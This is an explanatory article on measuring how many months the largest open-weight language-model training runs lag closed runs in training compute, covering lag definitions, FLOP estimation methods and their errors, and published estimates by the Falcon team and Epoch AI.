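# How Far the Largest Open-Weight Training Runs Trail the Largest Closed Runs in Compute

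## What does it mean to say that open-weight models lag in training compute?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train it, software runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some developers publish the finished weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep the weights private and sell access to a closed model. Since 2023 the largest training runs have mostly produced closed models, and open-weight runs of the same size have come later or have not yet happened. The compute lag is this delay, measured in months.

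That definition is loose. At least four quantities fit it, and on identical data they can differ by a year.

### Training compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it took. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP of its final training run. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second would need about eighty million years to do that many.

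The training compute figures in Epoch AI's database are the sum of the compute used for pretraining, the long first phase on a huge body of text, and fine-tuning, the later phases that adapt the model to its use. They exclude experiments, abandoned runs and the compute used to answer users' questions. Each figure therefore describes only one model and is a poor guide to how much hardware its developer owns.

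The size of a training run matters because bigger runs have tended to produce better models. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to greater scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. The relation is probably closer to logarithmic than proportional, with each tenfold increase in compute bringing a roughly similar gain in performance, so going from 10 to 100 units takes ten times as much additional compute as going from 1 to 10. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, raises the possibility that this is why the three best-resourced American laboratories have not pulled further away from open-weight developers.

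A third of the improvement comes from sources other than compute, which a developer with less compute can still work on. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. So a lag in compute does not translate directly into a lag in ability.

### Open-weight and closed

A model is open-weight if the public can download its trained weights, and closed if the developer keeps them private. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading because most of their developers release neither the training data nor the full training code.

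Epoch AI classifies the licences of downloadable models as unrestricted, restricted use, or non-commercial. It lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as restricted use, and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 2 as non-commercial. Access to closed models also varies. Outsiders can build software on some of them through an application programming interface (API), can use others only inside the developer's own product, and have no access to models that the developer never releases.

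Popular descriptions are usually narrower. TIME describes open models as ones that anyone may download, modify and use for almost any purpose, which does not fit models with non-commercial licences well. The broad definition makes more sense for measuring compute, because a licence governs what people may lawfully do with the weights and does not affect how much computation went into them or whether a copy will run. However, a rule that admitted only unrestricted licences would drop Llama 3.1 405B from the open-weight side and lengthen the lag.

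The comparison is also between models rather than companies, because one company can release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-120b for download but keeps GPT-5 closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only through an API.

### The compute frontier

For each group, the compute frontier at a given date is the largest training run released up to that date. In mathematical terms it is a running maximum:

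frontier(t) = the largest training compute among all models in the group released on or before t

The record for training compute among released models stays flat until a developer releases a model trained with more compute, then jumps. It never falls, even if the developer withdraws the record-holding model. A finished closed run does not count until its model is released, and Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The record can therefore be lower than the compute used in the largest run that exists.

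A single unusual model or bad estimate can set a running maximum for years. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind, from its preferred growth estimate because they skewed the whole trend. Both used far more training compute than other systems of their time, most of it to simulate games.

Partly for this reason, Epoch's term "frontier model" covers more than the single record-holder. The current database documentation counts any model in the top five by compute at its release, while an older copy, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), uses the top ten. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in growth rates between the top five, ten and fifteen. The cutoff can matter a good deal when measuring a lag, though, because one model's release date may determine the result.

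### Four ways to measure the distance

Suppose only six AI models had ever been trained, three closed and three open-weight, with their training compute measured in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The numbers are invented.

| Month of release | Closed run | Open-weight run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | |
| 6 | | 2 |
| 12 | 40 | |
| 18 | | 12 |
| 24 | 250 | |
| 30 | | 50 |

It is now month 36. How far behind are the open-weight models?

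| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking lag | Time from a closed run to the first open-weight run with at least as much compute | 18 months for each of the first two closed runs |
| Backward-looking lag | Time from the first closed run with at least the compute of a given open-weight run to that open-weight run | 6 months for every open-weight run |
| Trend lag | Horizontal distance between a line fitted to the largest closed runs and one fitted to the largest open-weight runs | 17 months |
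| Compute ratio | Largest closed run divided by largest open-weight run at the same date | 5 |

The forward-looking lag is three times the backward-looking one, and both are correct. They differ because the compute of the largest closed run rises in steps. The open-weight run of month 18, at 12 units, passes the closed run of month 0, at 10 units, so the forward-looking lag is 18 months. The first closed run of at least 12 units is the one of month 12, so the backward-looking lag is six months. An open-weight run nearly always falls between two closed steps, with the forward-looking lag measured from the lower step and the backward-looking lag from the upper one.

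The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can change a lot with the size of a single run. If the open-weight run of month 18 had used 9 units instead of 12, its backward-looking lag would be 18 months instead of 6, because the closed run of month 0 would be large enough to count. The forward-looking lag of that closed run would be 30 months instead of 18, because no open-weight run would match it until the next release. The trend lag would rise only from 17 months to just under 18. It is the steadiest of the four measures because it uses every point, but it depends on two straight lines drawn through the logarithm of compute, and no actual model needs to lie on either line.

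The lag also depends on whether it is measured only on release days or averaged over every day. The 6 months above holds on the day each open-weight model comes out. The lag then grows while the open-weight frontier stands still, and by month 30 the 12-unit run is 18 months behind the moment when closed models passed it. The average over that year is 12 months. Epoch AI averages day by day in its work on capabilities, where it compares scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number per model. Its results also depended on what counted as catching up. For the first five months of 2026, the average lag was four months when an open-weight model only had to be statistically hard to tell apart from the older closed one, and six when its score had to be strictly higher.

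Quoted lags can measure different things. TIME's statement that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4 describes a forward-looking lag in capabilities. A claim that today's best open-weight run is the size of a closed run from a year ago would describe a backward-looking lag in training compute. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show whether the gap has narrowed.

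### When no open-weight successor exists

No open-weight run in the invented history has matched the third closed run, at 250 units, so its forward-looking lag is unknown. As of month 36, the lag is at least 12 months. If there is still no match by month 48, this lower bound will be 24 months, even if no new models have been trained.

Statisticians call such data censored. Treating the 12 months as a finished lag makes the newest closed model appear to have the shortest lag simply because it is the newest. Dropping the unfinished cases and averaging the rest also favours short lags, because the only recent closed runs with finished lags are those that open-weight developers matched quickly.

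One could estimate the lag by extending the open-weight trend line. In the example, the line reaches 250 units between months 41 and 42, which would make the lag a little under 18 months. This forecast fails if open-weight developers stop scaling up or stop publishing weights.

The backward-looking lag avoids the problem, since both models it compares already exist. It is undefined in the rare case where the largest run of all is open-weight, because open-weight models are then ahead and there is no closed run of that size to count from. It also doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed run, which is often what people want to know.

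### From a ratio to months

The compute ratio is available at any date and needs no successor. To turn it into months, suppose that the closed frontier multiplies by a constant factor g every year and that the open-weight frontier follows the same path L months later. The closed frontier is then ahead by exactly L months of growth, so the ratio equals g raised to the power L/12. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

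lag in months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a closed-to-open compute ratio of 5 corresponds to a lag of 12 months, and a ratio of 10 to about 17 months (12 × ln 10 / ln 5). Doubling the ratio always adds roughly five months, so an estimate of either run's compute that is off by a factor of two changes the lag by about five months.

Fivefold is a reasonable figure to use. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at roughly five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. The interval carries over into the lag:

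| Compute ratio | Growth 4× a year | Growth 5× a year | Growth 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 30 | 29 months | 25 months | 23 months |

The formula assumes that both frontiers grow smoothly, but they rise in steps, so a ratio measured just after a record closed release makes the lag look long. In the invented history, the ratio is 3.3 in month 23, jumps to 21 in month 24 when the third closed run appears, and falls to 5 in month 30. At fivefold annual growth, the lag goes from 9 months to 23 and back to 12 within seven months, although both groups keep to the same long-run pace throughout.

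Converting a compute ratio into a lag in months also assumes steady growth. Compute for the largest closed models has grown fairly steadily. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and Epoch AI calculated that growth of four times a year from there would put the largest model of March 2023 at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of five times a year would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two. The same analysis found that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year, or 3.3 if the two AlphaGo systems are included. At 3.3 times a year, a tenfold gap in compute equals a lag of 23 months. Longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, after which growth could slow unless developers add chips faster.

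Last, a compute ratio converts to a single lag only if both groups' compute grows at the same rate. Otherwise there are two lags. The time since closed models were at the present open-weight level depends on how fast closed compute grew in the past. The time open-weight models will need to reach the present closed level depends on how fast open-weight compute grows from now on. For example, if closed compute is 10 times open-weight compute and has grown fivefold a year, while open-weight compute will grow threefold a year, the first lag is 17 months and the second is 25. The ratio also widens as long as closed compute grows faster, so any lag given in months soon goes out of date.

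The formula assumes that open-weight and closed training compute have grown at the same rate, which is not settled. A 2025 Epoch text, copied on Longterm Wiki, describes the scaling of open-weight models as comparable to that of the closed frontier. Epoch AI's figures up to May 2024 show training compute growing about fivefold a year for the top models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and sevenfold for those of Meta, then the developer of the largest open-weight models. The intervals overlap (three to ten for OpenAI, five to ten for Meta), so the difference may be noise. If open-weight compute did keep growing sevenfold a year, a tenfold gap would equal a lag of about 14 months, three months less than the standard conversion gives.

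## How is a model's training compute estimated, and how wrong can the figure be?

Developers seldom publish the number of operations a training run took, and for the newest closed models they publish almost nothing that would let an outsider work it out. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate most of the figures in its database. If it knows a model's size and the amount of training text, it calculates the operations from those. Otherwise it uses the chips and the hours they ran, a reported budget or, as a last resort, the model's test scores. Open-weight developers usually publish enough for the first method and closed developers usually don't, so the open and closed figures used to measure the lag tend to come from different methods with very different errors.

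### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the chips use each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2 FLOP per parameter.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. A model consists of layers stacked on one another, and each layer has two calculations to do, as Epoch AI sets out in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One finds how the error depends on the layer's own weights. The other finds how it depends on the layer's input, which the layer below needs for its own turn. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter and the whole cycle takes 6:

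training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is rounded. The lowest layer can skip the second calculation because there is no layer below it, and updating the weights adds a little compute, though developers do this only once per large batch of text. Both effects are small in a model with dozens of layers.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should count only these active parameters. DBRX, an open-weight model from the American company Databricks, has 36 billion active parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, so using the total by mistake would inflate its compute estimate almost elevenfold.

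Counting conventions can also cause errors. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which some developers and some measuring software count as one operation. Epoch AI's database counts it as two, according to *Estimation*, the methods section of its documentation, so a developer's figure copied without checking can be off by a factor of two. The database doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

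Counting works well when the inputs are public. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta stated. But the formula can also be applied to guesses. For GLM-4, a closed model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Epoch AI multiplied 6 by 10 trillion tokens and 200 billion parameters to get 1.2 × 10²⁵. The developer had said only that it used "ten trillions" of tokens, and the parameter count was unsourced outside speculation. Epoch AI gives that entry an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Yet in a 2025 list of very large models, it put an earlier version of GLM-4, with the same 1.2 × 10²⁵, under "High-precision", apparently because counting is usually a reliable method.

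### Chips and time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Real runs never reach the peak, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves.

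Utilisation is usually the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large distributed runs. The figures it collected earlier vary more: 25% for GPT-3, an assumed 33% in an OpenAI analysis, 43% to 52% for engineers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft who were trying hard to maximise it, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Using the highest of these figures instead of the lowest more than doubles the compute estimate. Developers rarely report utilisation, and Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the database's fields, gives it for only 63 of 3,731 models.

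Llama 3 70B, which Meta released with open weights in April 2024, is a good test because Epoch AI could apply both methods to it.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Hardware | 6.4 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion FLOP per second × 0.43 | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Epoch AI inferred the 0.43 utilization rate from Meta's larger 405B run, which achieved 38% to 41%, presuming that a model small enough to fit on one server would do a little better. The hardware estimate is 56% above the operation count. The two would agree if the chips had run at 28% of peak, or if some of the chip-hours went into interrupted work that never reached the final model, but nobody outside Meta can tell which happened.

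Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two figures, which is 7.9 × 10²⁴. This is a factor of 1.25 from each, a sensible compromise when errors multiply rather than add. But according to its documentation, Epoch AI prefers the count wherever there is enough information for one. The database is also inconsistent. Its entry for Hermes 2 Theta, which Nous Research built on top of Llama 3 70B, is 6.3 × 10²⁴, less than the entry for Llama 3 70B itself.

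The methods sometimes nearly agree. For Llama 2 70B, the previous generation, chip-hours at 40% utilisation give 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP and counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³, a gap of 9%. With full documentation, then, the error is somewhere between 10% and 60%, and no open-weight figure is likely to change the comparison with closed runs much.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, training data or hardware. Epoch AI used second-hand reporting to estimate which chips OpenAI used and for how long, and arrived at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The top of that interval is more than five times the bottom. Epoch AI notes in the database entry that this is a rough estimate, based on much less information than it has for most systems in the database.

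### Working back from spending

If only the budget is known, researchers can estimate the chip-hours from it. Mistral AI, a French company, reportedly spent under 20 million euros on training Mistral Large, a closed model released in February 2024. Epoch AI assumed that the money was spent renting H100 chips at €1.90 an hour, the rate of the cloud provider Scaleway. Twenty million euros would then buy about 10.5 million chip-hours. At 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 30% utilisation, that gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

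Every step in that estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI treated the reported sum, which was an upper limit, as the actual amount. The chip type is a guess. A company that rents thousands of chips for months may pay less than the listed price, and assuming 50% utilisation instead of 30% would raise the estimate to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method can still rule out much larger runs, since 20 million euros at anything like these prices could not have paid for 10²⁶ FLOP.

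Estimates are rougher when developers disclose only rough information. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whose upper end is about nine times the lower, and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the middle on a logarithmic scale.

### Reading compute off test scores

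When a developer discloses neither hardware nor budget, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method called imputation. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

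Algorithms improve, so a 2024 model gets more performance from each FLOP than a 2022 model. Epoch AI tried to account for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

To check the method, it left out models with known compute and estimated them as if they were unknown:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
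| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (whole family left out) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
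| Llama 3.1 405B (whole family left out) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The worst error was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored well for its compute, because the method can attribute a higher score only to more compute. Any developer with better algorithms or data than those used for the reference models will therefore appear to have used more compute than it did. Closed developers may well have both, in which case imputation overstates their compute and lengthens the estimated lag.

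Epoch AI combined imputation with clues about the hardware to estimate that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model in Google's first Gemini generation, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is only 24% below the estimate. The likely error is several times that gap, so it is uncertain whether Meta's model was the largest run anyone had released at the time.

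For GPT-4.5, a closed OpenAI model, the method seems to have erred in the other direction, giving too low a figure. In 2025 Epoch AI's list put the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and other evidence that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Even the lower result is about twice the estimate from benchmark scores.

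Mixing estimates from the two dates probably puts GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order. A later Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the imputed figure for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. A compute frontier built from these tables should, where possible, use estimates made with one method and at one date.

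Imputation mostly no longer works for the newest models. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, get part of their scores from compute used at the time of use, so Epoch AI doesn't apply the curves to them. It also chose not to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the reference models and its scores would have led to an overestimate.

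If a closed model's compute is estimated from its benchmark scores, then a compute lag measured against that estimate is partly a capability lag converted into FLOP. Epoch AI advises leaving imputed entries out of any analysis of how compute relates to benchmarks, and it seems right to leave them out of comparisons between a compute lag and a capability lag too.

### Confidence labels, and what they mean in months

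Each entry in the database has a label for its uncertainty. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% intervals. The conversion from a compute ratio to a lag applies to errors too. At the doubling time of 5.2 months that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier training compute, an estimate off by a factor of two shifts the lag by about five months, and the intervals behind the labels are worth much more:

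| Label | 90% interval | Error in either direction, at 5× a year | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 8 months | gpt-oss-120b, 4.9 × 10²⁴ (open-weight) |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 17 months | GLM-4.7, 4.4 × 10²⁴ (open-weight); GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ (closed) |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 26 months | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ (closed); Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ (closed) |

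In its 2026 table of benchmarked models, Epoch AI rates every compute figure for an open-weight model from 2025 onwards as Confident or Likely. The figures it rates as Speculative are for closed models, including GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Epoch AI's confidence labels are too coarse to use as error bars. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as the standard example of a Speculative estimate, while the 2026 table marks it Likely. The calculated interval for GPT-4, from 2.6 times below the central figure to 2.1 times above, is narrow enough for the stricter label Confident. Converted to months, the interval runs from seven below the central figure to five and a half above.

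A label also describes the least certain of three quantities: compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model can be labeled Likely because its dataset size is unknown, even if its compute is well established. An entry can have a label but no compute figure, as GPT-5.5 does.

For Grok 4, the Speculative range would run from 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4 used, to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Neither end is believable. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. At peak speed, the chips would perform 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the top of the range would require about 18 times as many H100-hours.

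The central estimate for Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, would require the chips to run at 57% of peak. At the more usual 30% to 50%, the total would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the low end could put Grok 4 about five months further back on the growth trend in training compute. Epoch AI based both the FLOP and chip-hour figures on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague", and on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports one such statement, that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, as it had for Grok 3. The amount used for Grok 3 is unknown, so the total can't be calculated from that statement.

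The lag is calculated from two compute estimates, so it carries the errors of both. If those errors are independent, the combined error, measured in logarithms, is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the closed figure is accurate to within a factor of ten and the open-weight figure to within a factor of three, their ratio is accurate to within a factor of about 13, which makes the lag uncertain by 19 months. Knowing the open-weight figure exactly would reduce that uncertainty only to 17 months. Better documentation from Meta or the Chinese laboratories would therefore barely improve the estimate of the lag, but it would become much more precise if OpenAI or xAI published a single compute figure.

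Errors shared by the open-weight and closed estimates would cancel in the ratio between them. If Epoch AI assumed too low a utilisation for every run, for example, all the figures would be too small by the same factor. But this cancellation would require estimating both from hardware, and the open-weight figures come mostly from counting operations.

### What the totals and the dataset leave out

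Counting pretraining tokens leaves out reinforcement learning and other later phases. In most models until September 2024, these phases used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but their compute has grown very fast since. The count also leaves out the compute of a larger model that wrote synthetic training text or served as a teacher whose outputs the smaller model learned to imitate. Epoch AI treats it as an open question whether to include the larger model's compute in the total.

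Whole models can also be missing from the database, because Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documentation that a model exists and was trained. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if, for example, it has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, sets a record on a recognised benchmark, or cost over a million dollars to train (or 1% of the most expensive model so far, if that is more). Any run near the frontier costs enough to qualify. When a model comes in several sizes, the database preferentially records the one that used the most compute, which suits a search for the largest runs.

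Epoch AI's staff find new models by following the news, the main laboratories' releases and benchmark rankings, and by running an automated web search every week. Prominent models usually get an entry within days, but less prominent ones can take months. A large open-weight run from an obscure laboratory could therefore go unrecorded for months, making the lag look longer than it is.

In June 2026 the database held 3,545 models. Another version, with 3,731 models, has a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. Most of the missing figures don't matter here, because small models don't affect a running maximum.

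Missing estimates do matter for the largest models, and they are mostly for closed ones. For its 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI checked the releases of every developer with enough hardware, the benchmark leaderboards (including two that focus on China) and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. It found 33 models, eight of which had no compute estimate. All eight were closed, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI was unsure whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

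Some estimates also disappear from later datasets. The 2025 list gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the 2026 table of benchmarked models leaves the field blank. That table also has no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's interactive chart leaves out models without an estimate. A missing entry can lower the maximum but never raise it, and most of the large missing runs are closed, so the omissions make the open models' lag look shorter.

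Noise has the opposite effect, because the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose three closed runs are exactly the same size, and each estimate is good to a factor of ten in the sense of the Likely label. If the errors are independent and symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the highest estimate will typically be about 3.3 times too large, which adds nine months to the lag. For three equal open-weight runs with estimates good to a factor of three, the highest will typically be only about 1.8 times too large, which takes four months off the lag. The difference in documentation can therefore by itself create an apparent lag of four or five months between two groups whose largest runs are the same size.

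It is unclear which of the two effects is larger. Much depends on the estimates for xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Grok 4, the two highest in these tables. Without them, the highest would be the 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, and the closed frontier would drop by a factor of 3.3, or nine months. None of Epoch AI's open-weight estimates relies on guesswork as much as these two do.

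## What did the published measurements of the lag find?

Two published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones use training compute. The Falcon team estimated a lag of about 18 months in November 2023, and Epoch AI estimated about a year in November 2024. Epoch AI's estimate also uses test scores, and most later studies use test scores alone.

### Falcon, November 2023

The 18-month figure originated in a chart caption in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a paper by Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues on how the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained three open-weight models. Under a chart on the growth of language models, they wrote that open models trail closed ones in pretraining compute by about 18 months, that the gap "is not widening", and that open runs above 10,000 petaFLOP-days are still rare.

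A petaFLOP-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The threshold of 10,000 petaFLOP-days is therefore 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, falls just short at 8.4 × 10²³. The largest of the new models, Falcon-180B, took 43,500 petaFLOP-days, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting operations gives the same result (6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens), so the open-weight side of the comparison is reliable.

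Falcon-180B is about the size of GPT-3 but took about 12 times as much compute to train, nearly all of the increase coming from training on more text. Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper had found that the amount of training text should grow along with the model, whereas researchers had earlier believed that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. The Falcon team followed the paper's advice and used about 19 tokens per parameter. An open-weight developer who knew this research could therefore use far more compute than GPT-3 took without building a larger model.

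The closed side is much weaker. For undocumented models such as GPT-4 the Falcon team had to devise its own approach, which it describes in an appendix. The caption also leaves open which kind of lag the 18 months are. One way to see how much this matters is to take Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, with its 90% interval, and convert the compute ratio into months at fivefold growth a year:

| Largest open-weight run | GPT-4 at 8.2 × 10²⁴ (low end) | GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ (central) | GPT-4 at 4.4 × 10²⁵ (high end) |
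|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B, 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Llama 2 70B, 8.4 × 10²³ | 17 months | 24 months | 30 months |

Eighteen months is a plausible estimate of the lag, but so is anything from six months to two and a half years. Including Falcon-180B lowers the central estimate from 24 months to 13, a shift almost as large as the one produced by the whole uncertainty about GPT-4. Falcon-180B was the measurers' own model. That doesn't make their estimate wrong, but the size of the shift shows how little data there was on the largest runs.

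The claim that the gap was not widening is harder to assess. A constant lag requires equal growth rates. If open-weight compute multiplies by g(open) every year and closed compute by g(closed), then one year of open-weight growth covers ground that took closed developers 12 × ln g(open) / ln g(closed) months. The backward-looking lag changes by whatever is left over:

change in lag per year = 12 × (1 − ln g(open) / ln g(closed)) months

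If training compute grows fourfold a year for open-weight models and fivefold for closed ones, the lag lengthens by 1.7 months a year. Over the three and a half years between GPT-3 and the Falcon paper, that would add about six months. Uncertainty about GPT-4 alone could shift the lag by roughly as much in either direction, so a widening of that size could easily go unnoticed in the chart. It seems safer to read the caption as ruling out only a rapidly widening gap.

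Under the formula, the result of any such test is also sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI put growth in training compute up to May 2024 at sevenfold a year for Meta's top models and fivefold for those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At those rates, the lag would shrink by 2.5 months a year. If Meta's growth were fivefold, the lower end of its interval, the lag would not shrink.

### Epoch AI, 2024

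Epoch AI first counted the downloadable models. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) found 84 with known training compute in June 2024. Most had used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the largest closed runs. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute had developed the largest, so the institute's Falcon-180B was still near the top of the open-weight list seven months after its paper came out.

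The full report came in November. According to TIME, Epoch AI's researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the top open and closed ones by benchmark scores and training compute. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier.

Cottier's statement is about performance, so the "about a year" that people quote from this report does not directly measure the compute lag. It is also an average over very different results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI, gives the range in Epoch AI's report as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If compute were the only difference between the two groups, a 5-month lag would mean the closed run was twice the size of the open-weight one, and a 22-month lag would mean it was 19 times the size. A pair of models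 cannot differ by both factors at once, so much of the spread must come from the tests or from differences between the models other than scale.

TIME's article doesn't explain how Epoch AI would get a lag out of the compute data, but there is a documented procedure for a closely related problem. In a study of Chinese language models, Epoch AI split its database into models developed in China and all others, and compared how fast the largest runs in each group were growing. It proceeded as follows:

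1. Count a model as Chinese if at least one organisation behind it had its headquarters in China.
2. Within each group, keep only the rolling top ten by training compute, meaning models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out.
3. From those, keep only language models and multimodal models (which also handle images or other media) released since 2018.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against time and fit two straight segments to each group, trying different dates for the break between them and keeping the best overall fit.

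Epoch AI found that the Chinese models had scaled up more slowly. The same procedure could be applied to open-weight and closed models, and the horizontal distance between their trend lines would be a trend lag.

The top-ten rule would probably lengthen that lag. A line fitted under this rule has more points than one fitted to a running maximum, but it passes through the middle of those points, some way below the record, and that distance can differ between the two groups. If the typical closed model in the top ten were 3 times smaller than the closed record, and the typical open-weight one 10 times smaller than the open-weight record, the lag between the two lines would be nine months longer than the lag between the two records. Open-weight models in 2024 look like a group whose typical model is far below the record, since most used less than 10²⁴ FLOP while Meta's Llama 3 70B used 7.9 ×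 10²⁴. Both ways of measuring the lag are valid, but the lines describe the typical large open-weight developer, while the records describe Meta.

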